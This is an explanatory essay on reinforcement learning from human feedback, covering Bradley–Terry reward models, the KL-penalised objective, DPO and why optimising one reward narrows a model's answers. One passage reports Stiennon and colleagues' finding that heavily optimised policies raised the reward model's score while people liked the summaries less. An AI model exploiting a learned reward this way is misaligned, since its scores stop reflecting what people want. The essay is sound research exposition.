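# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the case for a diverse set of human-judged behaviours

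## How human comparisons become a training objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it when they can recognise a good output but cannot write a formula for one. A program can check whether a sum is right or whether a piece of code runs, but nobody has a formula for how funny a joke is. Any stand-in, such as a pun in the last line or a surprising word, would also score bad jokes highly if they had the same feature. Most people, however, can read two jokes and say which one they prefer.

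To train a system from human feedback, developers ask people a question about a sample of its outputs, fit a predictor to the answers, and then adjust the system until the predictor scores its outputs highly. They use a predictor because people are too slow to judge every output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), from which most later work descends, pointed out that a learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could pay a person to watch. Developers could ask people other questions, but they have nearly always asked "which of these is better?", and the standard mathematics follows from that choice.

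### Policy, prompt, response and reward

Most of these systems today are language models. The text a user supplies is the prompt, and the model's answer is the response. The model writes its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and it is why the same request for a joke can produce two different jokes. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response.

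The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y|x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reward is a single number assigned to a response. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that shift the policy's probabilities towards responses with high rewards.

In classical reinforcement learning, an agent takes a series of actions, each action changes its situation, and the environment supplies the rewards. A standard exercise is balancing a pole on a moving cart, with one point for every moment the pole stays up. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists what changes in RLHF. Prompts come from a dataset, the whole response counts as one action, and the reward arrives once, at the end. The policy starts as a capable language model rather than from random behaviour. Most important, the reward is no longer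 a fixed part of the environment. Developers estimate it from human answers, and the estimate can be wrong.

The procedure that became standard has three steps. Developers first take a model that has learned to continue text from the internet and train it to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then collect people's comparisons of responses and use them to fit a reward model, which predicts a reward for any response. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the model, now called the policy, to earn high rewards from the reward model. The objective for this last step also uses the reference model, which is the model as it stood before the step began.

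### Fitting one number to many comparisons

To illustrate what a judge faces, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and set the results side by side. Both are competent rhyming poems, and no fact settles which is better, as one would settle who is president of the United States. Judges can still choose between them. Choosing takes less skill than writing a good poem, and it avoids the problem that one judge's seven out of ten may be another's five. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give than scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people wanted.

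Turning choices into rewards takes a model of how people choose. The usual one dates from 1952 and bears the names of its authors, Bradley and Terry. It supposes that each response has a hidden strength $r$, and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two strengths:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

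Chess ratings work on the same principle: the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how often one will beat the other.

Suppose that 100 people compare joke A with joke B and 75 prefer A. The model fits these answers exactly when $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.75$. The odds in favour of A are 3 to 1, and the gap in reward is the natural logarithm of the odds, $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. A 50-50 split would give a gap of zero. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves the prediction unchanged, so developers often choose a zero point afterwards. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted theirs so that summaries written by people had an average reward of zero.

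The model also predicts the results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats a third joke, C, by 3 to 1, the reward gaps add up to $2 \ln 3$, and A should beat C by 9 to 1. This relies on the strong assumption that all jokes fall on one line from worst to best. If judges instead prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 3 to 1, no set of strengths reproduces their answers, and the best fit gives all three jokes the same reward. Lambert lists failures of this kind among the places where the theory behind RLHF differs from practice.

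A real reward model has to score responses it has never met, so it cannot be a table of strengths. It is usually a language model with its last layer changed to put out one number. Training adjusts its parameters to make the judges' choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all comparisons, where $y_c$ is the response the judge chose and $y_r$ the one the judge rejected. In the joke example, a gap of zero gives an average loss of 0.69. At a gap of 1.10 the loss reaches its lowest point, 0.56. If the reward model overshoots to a gap of 3, the 25 people who preferred B become so improbable that the loss climbs to 0.80, worse than having no opinion at all. Disagreement among judges thus keeps rewards moderate. Where every judge chose A, there is no such brake, and a larger gap always lowers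 the loss. Partly for this reason developers commonly pass over the comparisons only once in training.

Christiano and colleagues corrected for carelessness by assuming a 10% chance that a judge answers at random, however obvious the better option. Under that assumption, a 75 to 25 split implies a stronger underlying preference of 3.5 to 1, and the gap in the joke example rises from 1.10 to about 1.25.

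Some of what judges know is never used to fit the reward model. In the work of Christiano and colleagues, judges could also answer that two options were equally good or that they could not compare them. An "equal" answer counted as half a vote for each option, and "cannot compare" answers were left out of the data. Anthropic's early work on its assistant Claude let people record their preference on an eight-point scale and then, as Lambert recounts, reduced it to a choice between the two responses for training. A judge who finds that two responses differ in kind, with neither one better, cannot record that in the data.

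Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on summaries of Reddit posts. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger of the two models scored the correct version higher 97% of the time. On summaries of news articles, which it had not seen in training, it agreed with human judges 66.5% of the time, close to the 66.9% rate at which the judges agreed with one another. But it was biased against shorter summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the improved version in 76% of cases, while the reward model scored it higher in only 63%. Such a bias is small in any one comparison, but the next step of the procedure can amplify it by searching for whatever the reward model scores highly.

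### The objective and its optimum

The simplest training objective, maximising reward alone, can make the policy's output worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against the same reward model, with progressively looser limits on optimisation, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, predicted quality kept rising while people liked the summaries less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. These heavily optimised policies were producing summaries unlike those in the comparisons used to train the reward model.

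The usual remedy is a charge for moving away from the reference model. For each prompt the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average reward of responses sampled from the policy. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here, the divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. If a response is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference model and $\beta$ is 0.5, the penalty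 subtracts $0.5 \ln 2$, about 0.35, from that response's reward.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text for which the reward model's judgements are useful, and it discourages the policy from "collapsing to a single mode", or giving one sort of answer every time. The risk to variety was therefore known in 2020.

In practice the policy approaches this goal by trial. It samples responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, in the early work one by the name of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), nudges the parameters to make the better-scoring responses more likely. But the best possible policy for the objective can also be worked out on paper, and Lambert gives the derivation in full. Write both terms as one average over the policy's responses, change the sign, and divide by $\beta$. The task is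 now to minimise the average of

$$\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}$$

Next, multiply each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The products do not add up to one, so divide them by their sum, $Z(x)$, to get a proper set of probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, only the KL divergence needs to be minimised, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

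The optimal policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. If the reference model is equally likely to tell either of the two jokes and $\beta = 1$, the reward gap of $\ln 3$ makes A three times as likely as B. The trained model then tells A 75% of the time, which is also the share of judges who preferred it. The two shares match only at $\beta = 1$ and with equal starting probabilities; a smaller $\beta$ makes A even more likely. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the trained model does too, whatever the reward.

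### Direct preference optimisation

The same formula makes a shortcut possible. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from May 2023, trains on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without fitting a separate reward model and without sampling from the policy. It starts by solving the equation for the optimum the other way round, for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

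Any policy can then stand in for a reward model: the reward of a response is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes it than the reference model does. The troublesome term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the probabilities of the two responses under the two models:

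$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

For the two jokes at $\beta = 1$, this loss is lowest when the policy produces A three times as often as B, as before.

DPO and reinforcement learning share an optimum in theory, but they can end in different places in practice. DPO learns from responses collected beforehand, often from other models, while reinforcement learning scores what the policy produces now. The DPO loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses. Lambert describes how training can therefore lower the probability of both, the rejected one faster, which may shift probability towards responses that appear nowhere in the data. He reports that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but that many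 developers use it because it is much simpler to run. For the question of variety, the shared optimum matters more than these differences, because it means both methods train towards the same spread of answers.

### From simulated robots to chat assistants

Researchers had people score a learning agent's actions well before language models were useful. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, brought the idea to deep neural networks. Their judges watched pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. The system learned most of the tasks from between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback, with people seeing less than 1% of what the agent did. In the best-known result, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback. A backflip, like a joke, is something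 anyone can recognise, but the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward function for it.

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to summaries, using nearly 65,000 comparisons. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) on human feedback, and judges preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. Length explains some of this difference, because the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which cover more. Correcting for length reduced the preference for these models by about five percentage points, but judges still preferred the largest model's summaries in about 65% of comparisons.

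OpenAI moved from one task to requests of all kinds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, and its version of the three steps became the template for the field. Forty contractors supplied the judgements. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model 33,000 and the reinforcement learning 31,000. Judges preferred responses from the smallest InstructGPT, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year and said it had used the same methods to train it.

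In that paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values more broadly. Of the prompts used for the reward model, 45.6% asked the model to generate text, such as a story, 11.2% asked it to brainstorm, and 2.6% asked a question whose answer was in the prompt. More than half of the prompts were therefore requests with many good answers, and the reward model learned to rank those answers.

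### What human preferences are combined with now

RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows the imitation of internet text. The main addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check. The model gets one point if its final answer to a mathematics problem is correct or its code passes the tests, and zero otherwise. Lambert traces the change through a series of published training procedures. Tülu 3, an open model from late 2024, was trained on about a million supervised fine-tuning examples, then about a million preference pairs, and then briefly with reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1, in January 2025, reversed the proportions, with long runs on checkable reasoning problems first and reward models for general preferences added in the last stage.

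In 2026, developers also train separate specialist models for different skills and merge them into one by having the final model write responses while the specialists grade each token. Kimi K3 has nine such specialists, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra have more than ten each, and GLM-5 goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before the merger. Human preferences are one of several ingredients in this training. The KL penalty is no longer universal either. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have dropped it because an answer key is harder to exploit than a reward model and they want the policy to explore freely.

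Even when training still uses comparisons, a language model often makes them instead of a person. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs a dollar or more, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent. Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the first documented large-scale use of such model feedback. In it, a language model picks the better of two responses using a written list of principles. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while a model's are consistent but systematically biased, including towards its own writing. Companies do not publish how much human and model feedback they each use. Nvidia reports using a mixture of the two for several of its Nemotron models, and Lambert thinks model feedback has not replaced human feedback.

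Rubrics extend this to tasks with no answer key. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt. For a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, the criteria might be that the response names exactly five artefacts, that each comes from a different culture, and that the prose is clear and engaging. A language model checks the response against each criterion, and the results are combined into a single scalar reward, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes in its comparison of the main kinds of reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses fixed rules to add together rubric scores, an overall score and the results of code-based checks, and acknowledges that these rules have no special handling for sharp disagreement between the sources.

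Such systems still depend on human comparisons, usually to test whether a rubric leads a judge to the response that people preferred. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes the rubric, another uses it to judge two responses, and both earn a reward when the verdict matches the recorded preference. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) has the judge score each response separately, then rewards it for ranking the pair as people did. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains on 60,000 preference pairs, and for 12,000 of them people also wrote down what was good or bad about the responses. These comments are used to better predict which response people prefer.

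The methods of 2026 differ from InstructGPT mainly in where the reward comes from. Answer keys, rubrics and model judges each give one response a single numerical score, and training still adjusts the policy to increase that score.

### The same recipe with another question

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, call this a "relatively narrow recipe". They object to maximising a learned reward that represents average preference, especially in creative work such as generating images from text, where a user may want several good results that differ. They do not object to learning from people, and they attribute the success of reward models to people's ability to recognise quality even though it is hard to define. Difference is also hard to define, since a formula for what makes two pictures of the same subject interestingly different is no easier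 to write than one for what makes a joke funny.

The method still trains a predictor on human comparisons, but it changes the question put to the judges. A judge sees three outputs and says whether the second or the third is more similar to the first, without judging which is better. From many such answers, the predictor learns to place outputs in a space where more different outputs are farther apart. A search procedure then looks for the best output in each region of that space.

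Ding and colleagues' short argument for this has five steps when set out in full, though they do not number them.

1. The usual method fits one number to each response. This much is plain from the Bradley–Terry model, which has room for better and worse and for nothing else. Two responses with equal rewards may be near-copies or may have nothing in common, and the reward model gives no sign of which.

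2. Optimising that number concentrates the policy on the responses that score highest. The formula for the optimum makes this a matter of degree: at $\beta = 0.5$, the joke that 75% of judges preferred takes up 90% of the telling. How far the effect goes in practice depends on the size of the penalty and of the gaps in reward, and also on how varied the reference model was to begin with.

3. The lost variety was worth having. Ding and colleagues give three reasons. A search that keeps different candidates alive is less likely to get stuck on a mediocre solution, people whose taste is not the average one get something they like, and a wider range of outputs can offset a model's biases, for instance in gender or ethnicity. None of these applies to a sum with one right answer. The step holds for requests with many good answers, and someone still has to say which differences count.

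4. People can judge difference, even where they cannot define it. The whole proposal rests on this, and it is an empirical claim. If judges answered the similarity question at random, or each by a private standard, the predictor would have nothing to learn.

5. Optimising for a set of responses, each the best of its kind, recovers the variety without giving up quality. The search needs a measure of quality for this as well as a measure of difference, so a score for better and worse stays in the procedure. The similarity judgements settle which responses compete with one another for a place.

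## Why optimising one reward narrows the answers

The formula for the best possible policy also gives the amount of variety that training would remove if it succeeded completely. Write the formula for two responses to the same prompt, joke A and joke B, and divide one by the other. The sum $Z(x)$ cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}\right)$$

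The odds of A against B after training equal the odds under the reference model multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward gap and $\beta$. Using this ratio, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that under common settings the objective often has no varied solution, even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation.

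### Small preferences become near-certainties

In the Bradley–Terry model, if a share $p$ of judges prefers A, the reward gap is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. When the reference model is equally likely to tell either joke, the odds after training are therefore

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove this and give an example. If 80% of people prefer joke A to joke B, the odds in favour of A are 4 to 1. Training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises those odds to the tenth power, which gives 1,048,576 to 1. The trained model would then tell joke B, which one person in five preferred, about once in a million tries. They give the usual range of $\beta$ as 0.01 to 0.1, so the exponent, $1/\beta$, is usually between 10 and 100.

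The same formula gives A's share of the telling for other levels of agreement:

| Judges who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

A strong consensus is not needed. At $\beta = 0.01$, a majority of 51% is enough to make one joke all but disappear.

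These figures assume rewards on the scale of the Bradley–Terry model. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so the effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the size of the rewards. Rewards between zero and one have smaller gaps, but developers may pair them with a smaller $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better response more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

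Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty, which does two jobs at once. It can be split into two terms:

$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\, H(\pi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. The first term is a bonus for spread, and the second is a bonus for text that is likely under the reference model. Because $\beta$ multiplies both, a developer who lowers it to let the model move further from the reference model also lowers the bonus for spread. Soft Preference Learning separates the two by giving each term its own coefficient.

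The loss of variety extends to choices on which nobody holds an opinion. Slocum and colleagues give the example of choosing between two synonyms in a sentence. Judges split about evenly between them, but a small imbalance in the preference data is enough to make the trained model use one word nearly every time. Narrowing can also make the model miss correct answers. Suppose that 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy tries coordinates about once in 59 attempts, which seriously handicaps it on problems that only coordinates can solve.

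### Equally good answers keep the odds they started with

When two responses have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and their odds are the same as under the reference model. If the reference model produces joke A nine times as often as an equally good joke B, so does the optimal policy. Changing $\beta$ has no effect, because it only scales the difference in reward, which is zero.

Ties of this kind are rare among learned rewards but standard among verifiable ones, where every correct answer earns one point. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a common method 45% of the time and by a rare method 5% of the time, and gets it wrong the other half of the time. A policy that reaches the optimum and makes no errors doubles both shares, using the common method 90% of the time and the rare one 10%. GX-Chen and colleagues still count this against the objective, because they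 call a policy varied only if all of its high-reward answers are likely. But training has kept the ratio between the two methods at nine to one, so it has not narrowed the range of correct answers. The variety of the trained model's answers then depends on how much variety the reference model had left, particularly after supervised fine-tuning.

If the rarer answer is also the better one, which of the two the policy favours depends on $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues simulate a policy with two good answers, the first with a reward of 0.75 and the second with a reward of 1. The reference model gives the first about 6.7 times the probability of the second. Their formula predicts that the two will be equally likely at $\beta \approx 0.132$, and in the simulation the first is more likely at 0.15 and the second at 0.10. By the same calculation, the second is more than ten billion times as likely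 as the first at 0.01. The range of $\beta$ in which both answers are common is narrow and differs for every pair.

Researchers who want to keep variety have sometimes tried replacing the usual penalty, reverse KL, with forward KL. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses. Forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference model's responses, so it becomes very large if the policy almost never produces something that the reference model produces often. A common rule of thumb is that minimising reverse KL fits one peak of a distribution, while minimising forward KL covers them all.

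GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for forward KL as well. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective. The value of a little extra probability must therefore be the same for every response that the reference model can produce. For a response $y$ this value is $r(y) + \beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$. Call the common value $\Lambda$ and solve for the policy:

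$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

Two responses with the same reward have the same denominator, so the odds between them are again the same as in the reference model, and the 90/10 split is unchanged under either penalty.

However, the probabilities no longer depend exponentially on the reward. For the 80/20 preference at $\beta = 0.1$, solving this equation gives 96.5% and 3.5%, or about 28 to 1, whereas reverse KL gives a million to one. The choice of penalty can therefore matter considerably when rewards differ. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) reports that a penalty computed on samples from the initial policy made models more likely to succeed at mathematics and at writing database queries, both on a single attempt and at least once in several. This is consistent with the result for ties, because keeping the reference model's odds is an improvement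 if ordinary training would have lost them.

### Judges prefer the familiar

So far the rewards have stood for what people want. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they also contain a preference for familiar text, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

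$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x) + \epsilon(x)$$

The first term is how well the response does its job. The second measures how typical the response is, using its probability under a base model, one trained only to continue text. The weight $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ is noise.

To estimate $\alpha$, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more typical response in a pair tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each give or take 0.07. Chance is not a plausible explanation, but part of the effect may reflect real differences in quality. Two equally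 correct responses can differ in clarity, and clear prose may well be more typical, in which case the estimate would count a preference for clarity as bias.

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives the reference probability a second time. The term $\exp(\alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\beta)$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, and it multiplies the $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ already there:

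$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Equally good jokes no longer keep their starting odds. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are raised to the power of 6.7. If the reference model tells one joke 60% of the time and an equally good one 40%, the odds of 1.5 to 1 become $1.5^{6.7}$, or about 15 to 1, and the split becomes roughly 94/6. If the split started at 90/10, the odds would become more than two million to one.

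Those figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality as the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. The two are the same for a one-token answer. If judges respond to the average, the bias must be divided by 200 when comparing two 200-token responses. The exponent then falls from 6.7 to about 1.03, and the 60/40 split hardly changes. The size of the effect on stories and essays depends on how much real judges' preference for familiar text grows with its length, which is an open question.

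### Training updates favour what is already common

GX-Chen and colleagues asked a language model with 3 billion parameters for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving a single answer, usually 1, which had been the likelier one at the start. The formula for ties does not readily explain this result, because at the optimum the model would have kept its starting odds. Unless the model had almost never said 2 to begin with, training made its answers narrower than they would have been at the optimum.

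Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give an explanation. They consider a policy that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes. It gives outcome $i$ a score and turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$ in the way a language model does for its next token. Training follows the gradient of expected reward, which means that it changes the scores in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. The log-odds between two outcomes then change at the rate

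$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where the advantage $a_i$ is the reward of outcome $i$ minus the policy's current average reward. Each advantage is multiplied by the probability of its own outcome, because an outcome contributes to training only as often as the policy produces it. If two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the more common one gets the larger push. That makes it more common still, and the next push is larger again.

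Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 20%, and a wrong answer 50%, and each correct answer earns one point. The split between the correct answers starts at 60/40. Under the equation, it becomes 83/17 by the time errors fall to 1%, and 93/7 by the time they fall to 0.1%. It keeps widening as long as any errors remain. This happens without any sampling noise, and even though both correct answers earn the same reward throughout.

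Under expected return, collapse depends on the rewards and the training step, although Sinha and colleagues conclude that it is inevitable. In their own equation, all advantages are zero if every outcome has the same reward, so nothing changes unless there are some worse outcomes to train away from. If each score rose at the rate $a_i$, without the factor $p_i$, the two correct answers would keep their 60/40 split while the errors vanished, and the policy would earn the same reward in the end. The narrowing comes from maximising expected reward with a step that includes $p_i$, as nearly all developers do.

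Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that a policy that gives one correct answer every time and a policy that gives all correct answers equally often both score the maximum. They also examine group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the usual algorithm for verifiable rewards, which samples a group of responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In expectation, each update widens the gap between a common correct answer and a rare one. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, likewise prove that right-or-wrong rewards give no advantage to concentrating on a few correct answers, and attribute this concentration to the course of training.

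Chance can start the narrowing even when no answer is ahead. In a toy version with three equally likely correct outputs, Lochab and colleagues found that GRPO still settled on one of them, which had happened to come up more often in the early samples. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this with genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population. It derives that the fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so larger groups slow the drift but don't remove it.

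An answer that becomes rare enough is also seldom sampled in training. In a group of 16 responses, an answer that the policy gives 1% of the time has a 15% chance of appearing. At 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%. When the answer doesn't appear, it gets no reinforcement, and its probability falls a little further each time other answers are reinforced.

Sinha and colleagues tested their explanation on a grid where an agent could walk to either of two goals for the same reward. Thirty-five paths led to one goal and seven to the other. The agent found both early in training, so lack of exploration was not the problem, but under GRPO it eventually went to the goal with more paths nearly every time. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome had occurred in the group, which cancels the factor $p_i$, the agent kept visiting both. The same change helped a language model with 4 billion parameters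 propose cause-and-effect diagrams consistent with some data. Ordinary GRPO recovered 16% of the valid diagrams, and the corrected version recovered 44%. Since the rest of the algorithm stayed the same, this is good evidence that the factor substantially reduces diversity.

A KL penalty works against the feedback by pulling the odds back towards the reference model's. Sinha and colleagues accept this but think the penalty needs careful tuning. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty, so their training lacks this check on the feedback. The feedback is also probably not the only cause of the narrowing. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists other possible causes from recent work, including PPO's limits on the size of each update and biases from the network's architecture, and adds one of its own, the accumulation of variance over long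 training.

### What the objections leave standing

Ding and colleagues' argument for collecting similarity judgements depends on this analysis establishing both that optimising a reward concentrates the policy and that the lost variety was worth having. Some of the objections concern whether and how much the policy concentrates, and one concerns the value of the lost variety.

The optimum never rules out an answer that the reference model could give, since multiplying a positive probability by an exponential leaves it positive. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to write flawed reasoning and another to detect it, and they count this property of the KL penalty as avoiding mode collapse. The property does refute the strict claim that optimisation eliminates answers, but it makes little difference to a user. If a joke has a one-in-a-million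 chance of being given, someone who asks for a hundred jokes has about one chance in ten thousand of seeing it.

However, the odds between two responses can overstate how dominant the favourite is. Suppose a million other jokes are each as likely as A at the start, and each loses to A by 80 to 20. At $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy tells A only 51% of the time and one of the others the rest of the time. Most open requests have very many possible responses, and a policy can spread its probability over a large number of near-equals. The number of different answers that remain has to be measured, because the ratio formula gives only how training shifts the odds between each pair.

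A larger $\beta$ reduces the concentration, as the table shows, but it also lets through more bad answers. At $\beta = 1$, a bad joke that loses to A by 95 to 5 still turns up once for every 19 tellings of A, and there are far more bad jokes than good ones. Developers use small values because they want the model to improve on the reference model. A larger $\beta$ also doesn't help with ties, because tied answers keep their starting odds at any value. It does weaken typicality bias. At $\beta = 1$, the exponent falls from 6.7 to 1.57, and the 60/40 split becomes 65/35.

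*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a fixed penalty cannot always prevent this narrowing. For any degree of concentration short of complete, the optimal policy is at least that concentrated on one strategy once the reward gap is large enough relative to $\beta$. With two strategies that start out equally likely, 99% concentration requires a gap of 4.6 times $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a preference of 61 to 39 among judges is enough. The theorem also shows that a penalty that is large relative to the gaps preserves variety, but the same $\beta$ has to serve every prompt, and the gaps differ from prompt to prompt.

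Early systems adjusted $\beta$ during training. The RLHF Book's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* recounts that the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target for the KL divergence and used a controller to raise $\beta$ when the policy was too far from the reference model and lower it when it was too close. Limiting the divergence doesn't necessarily preserve variety, because a policy can lose variety with little divergence. Going from two equally likely jokes to one produces a divergence of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and going from a thousand equally likely jokes to one produces 6.9, so a limit of 7 allows either.

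Real training also stops before the optimum, and developers have good reason to stop, since people liked Stiennon and colleagues' summaries less once optimisation had gone too far. This objection holds for unequal rewards, where training moves the odds only part of the way towards the million-to-one figure. It fails for equal rewards because, although the optimum would have kept the starting odds, the updates themselves can narrow the answers, and stopping early does not prevent that.

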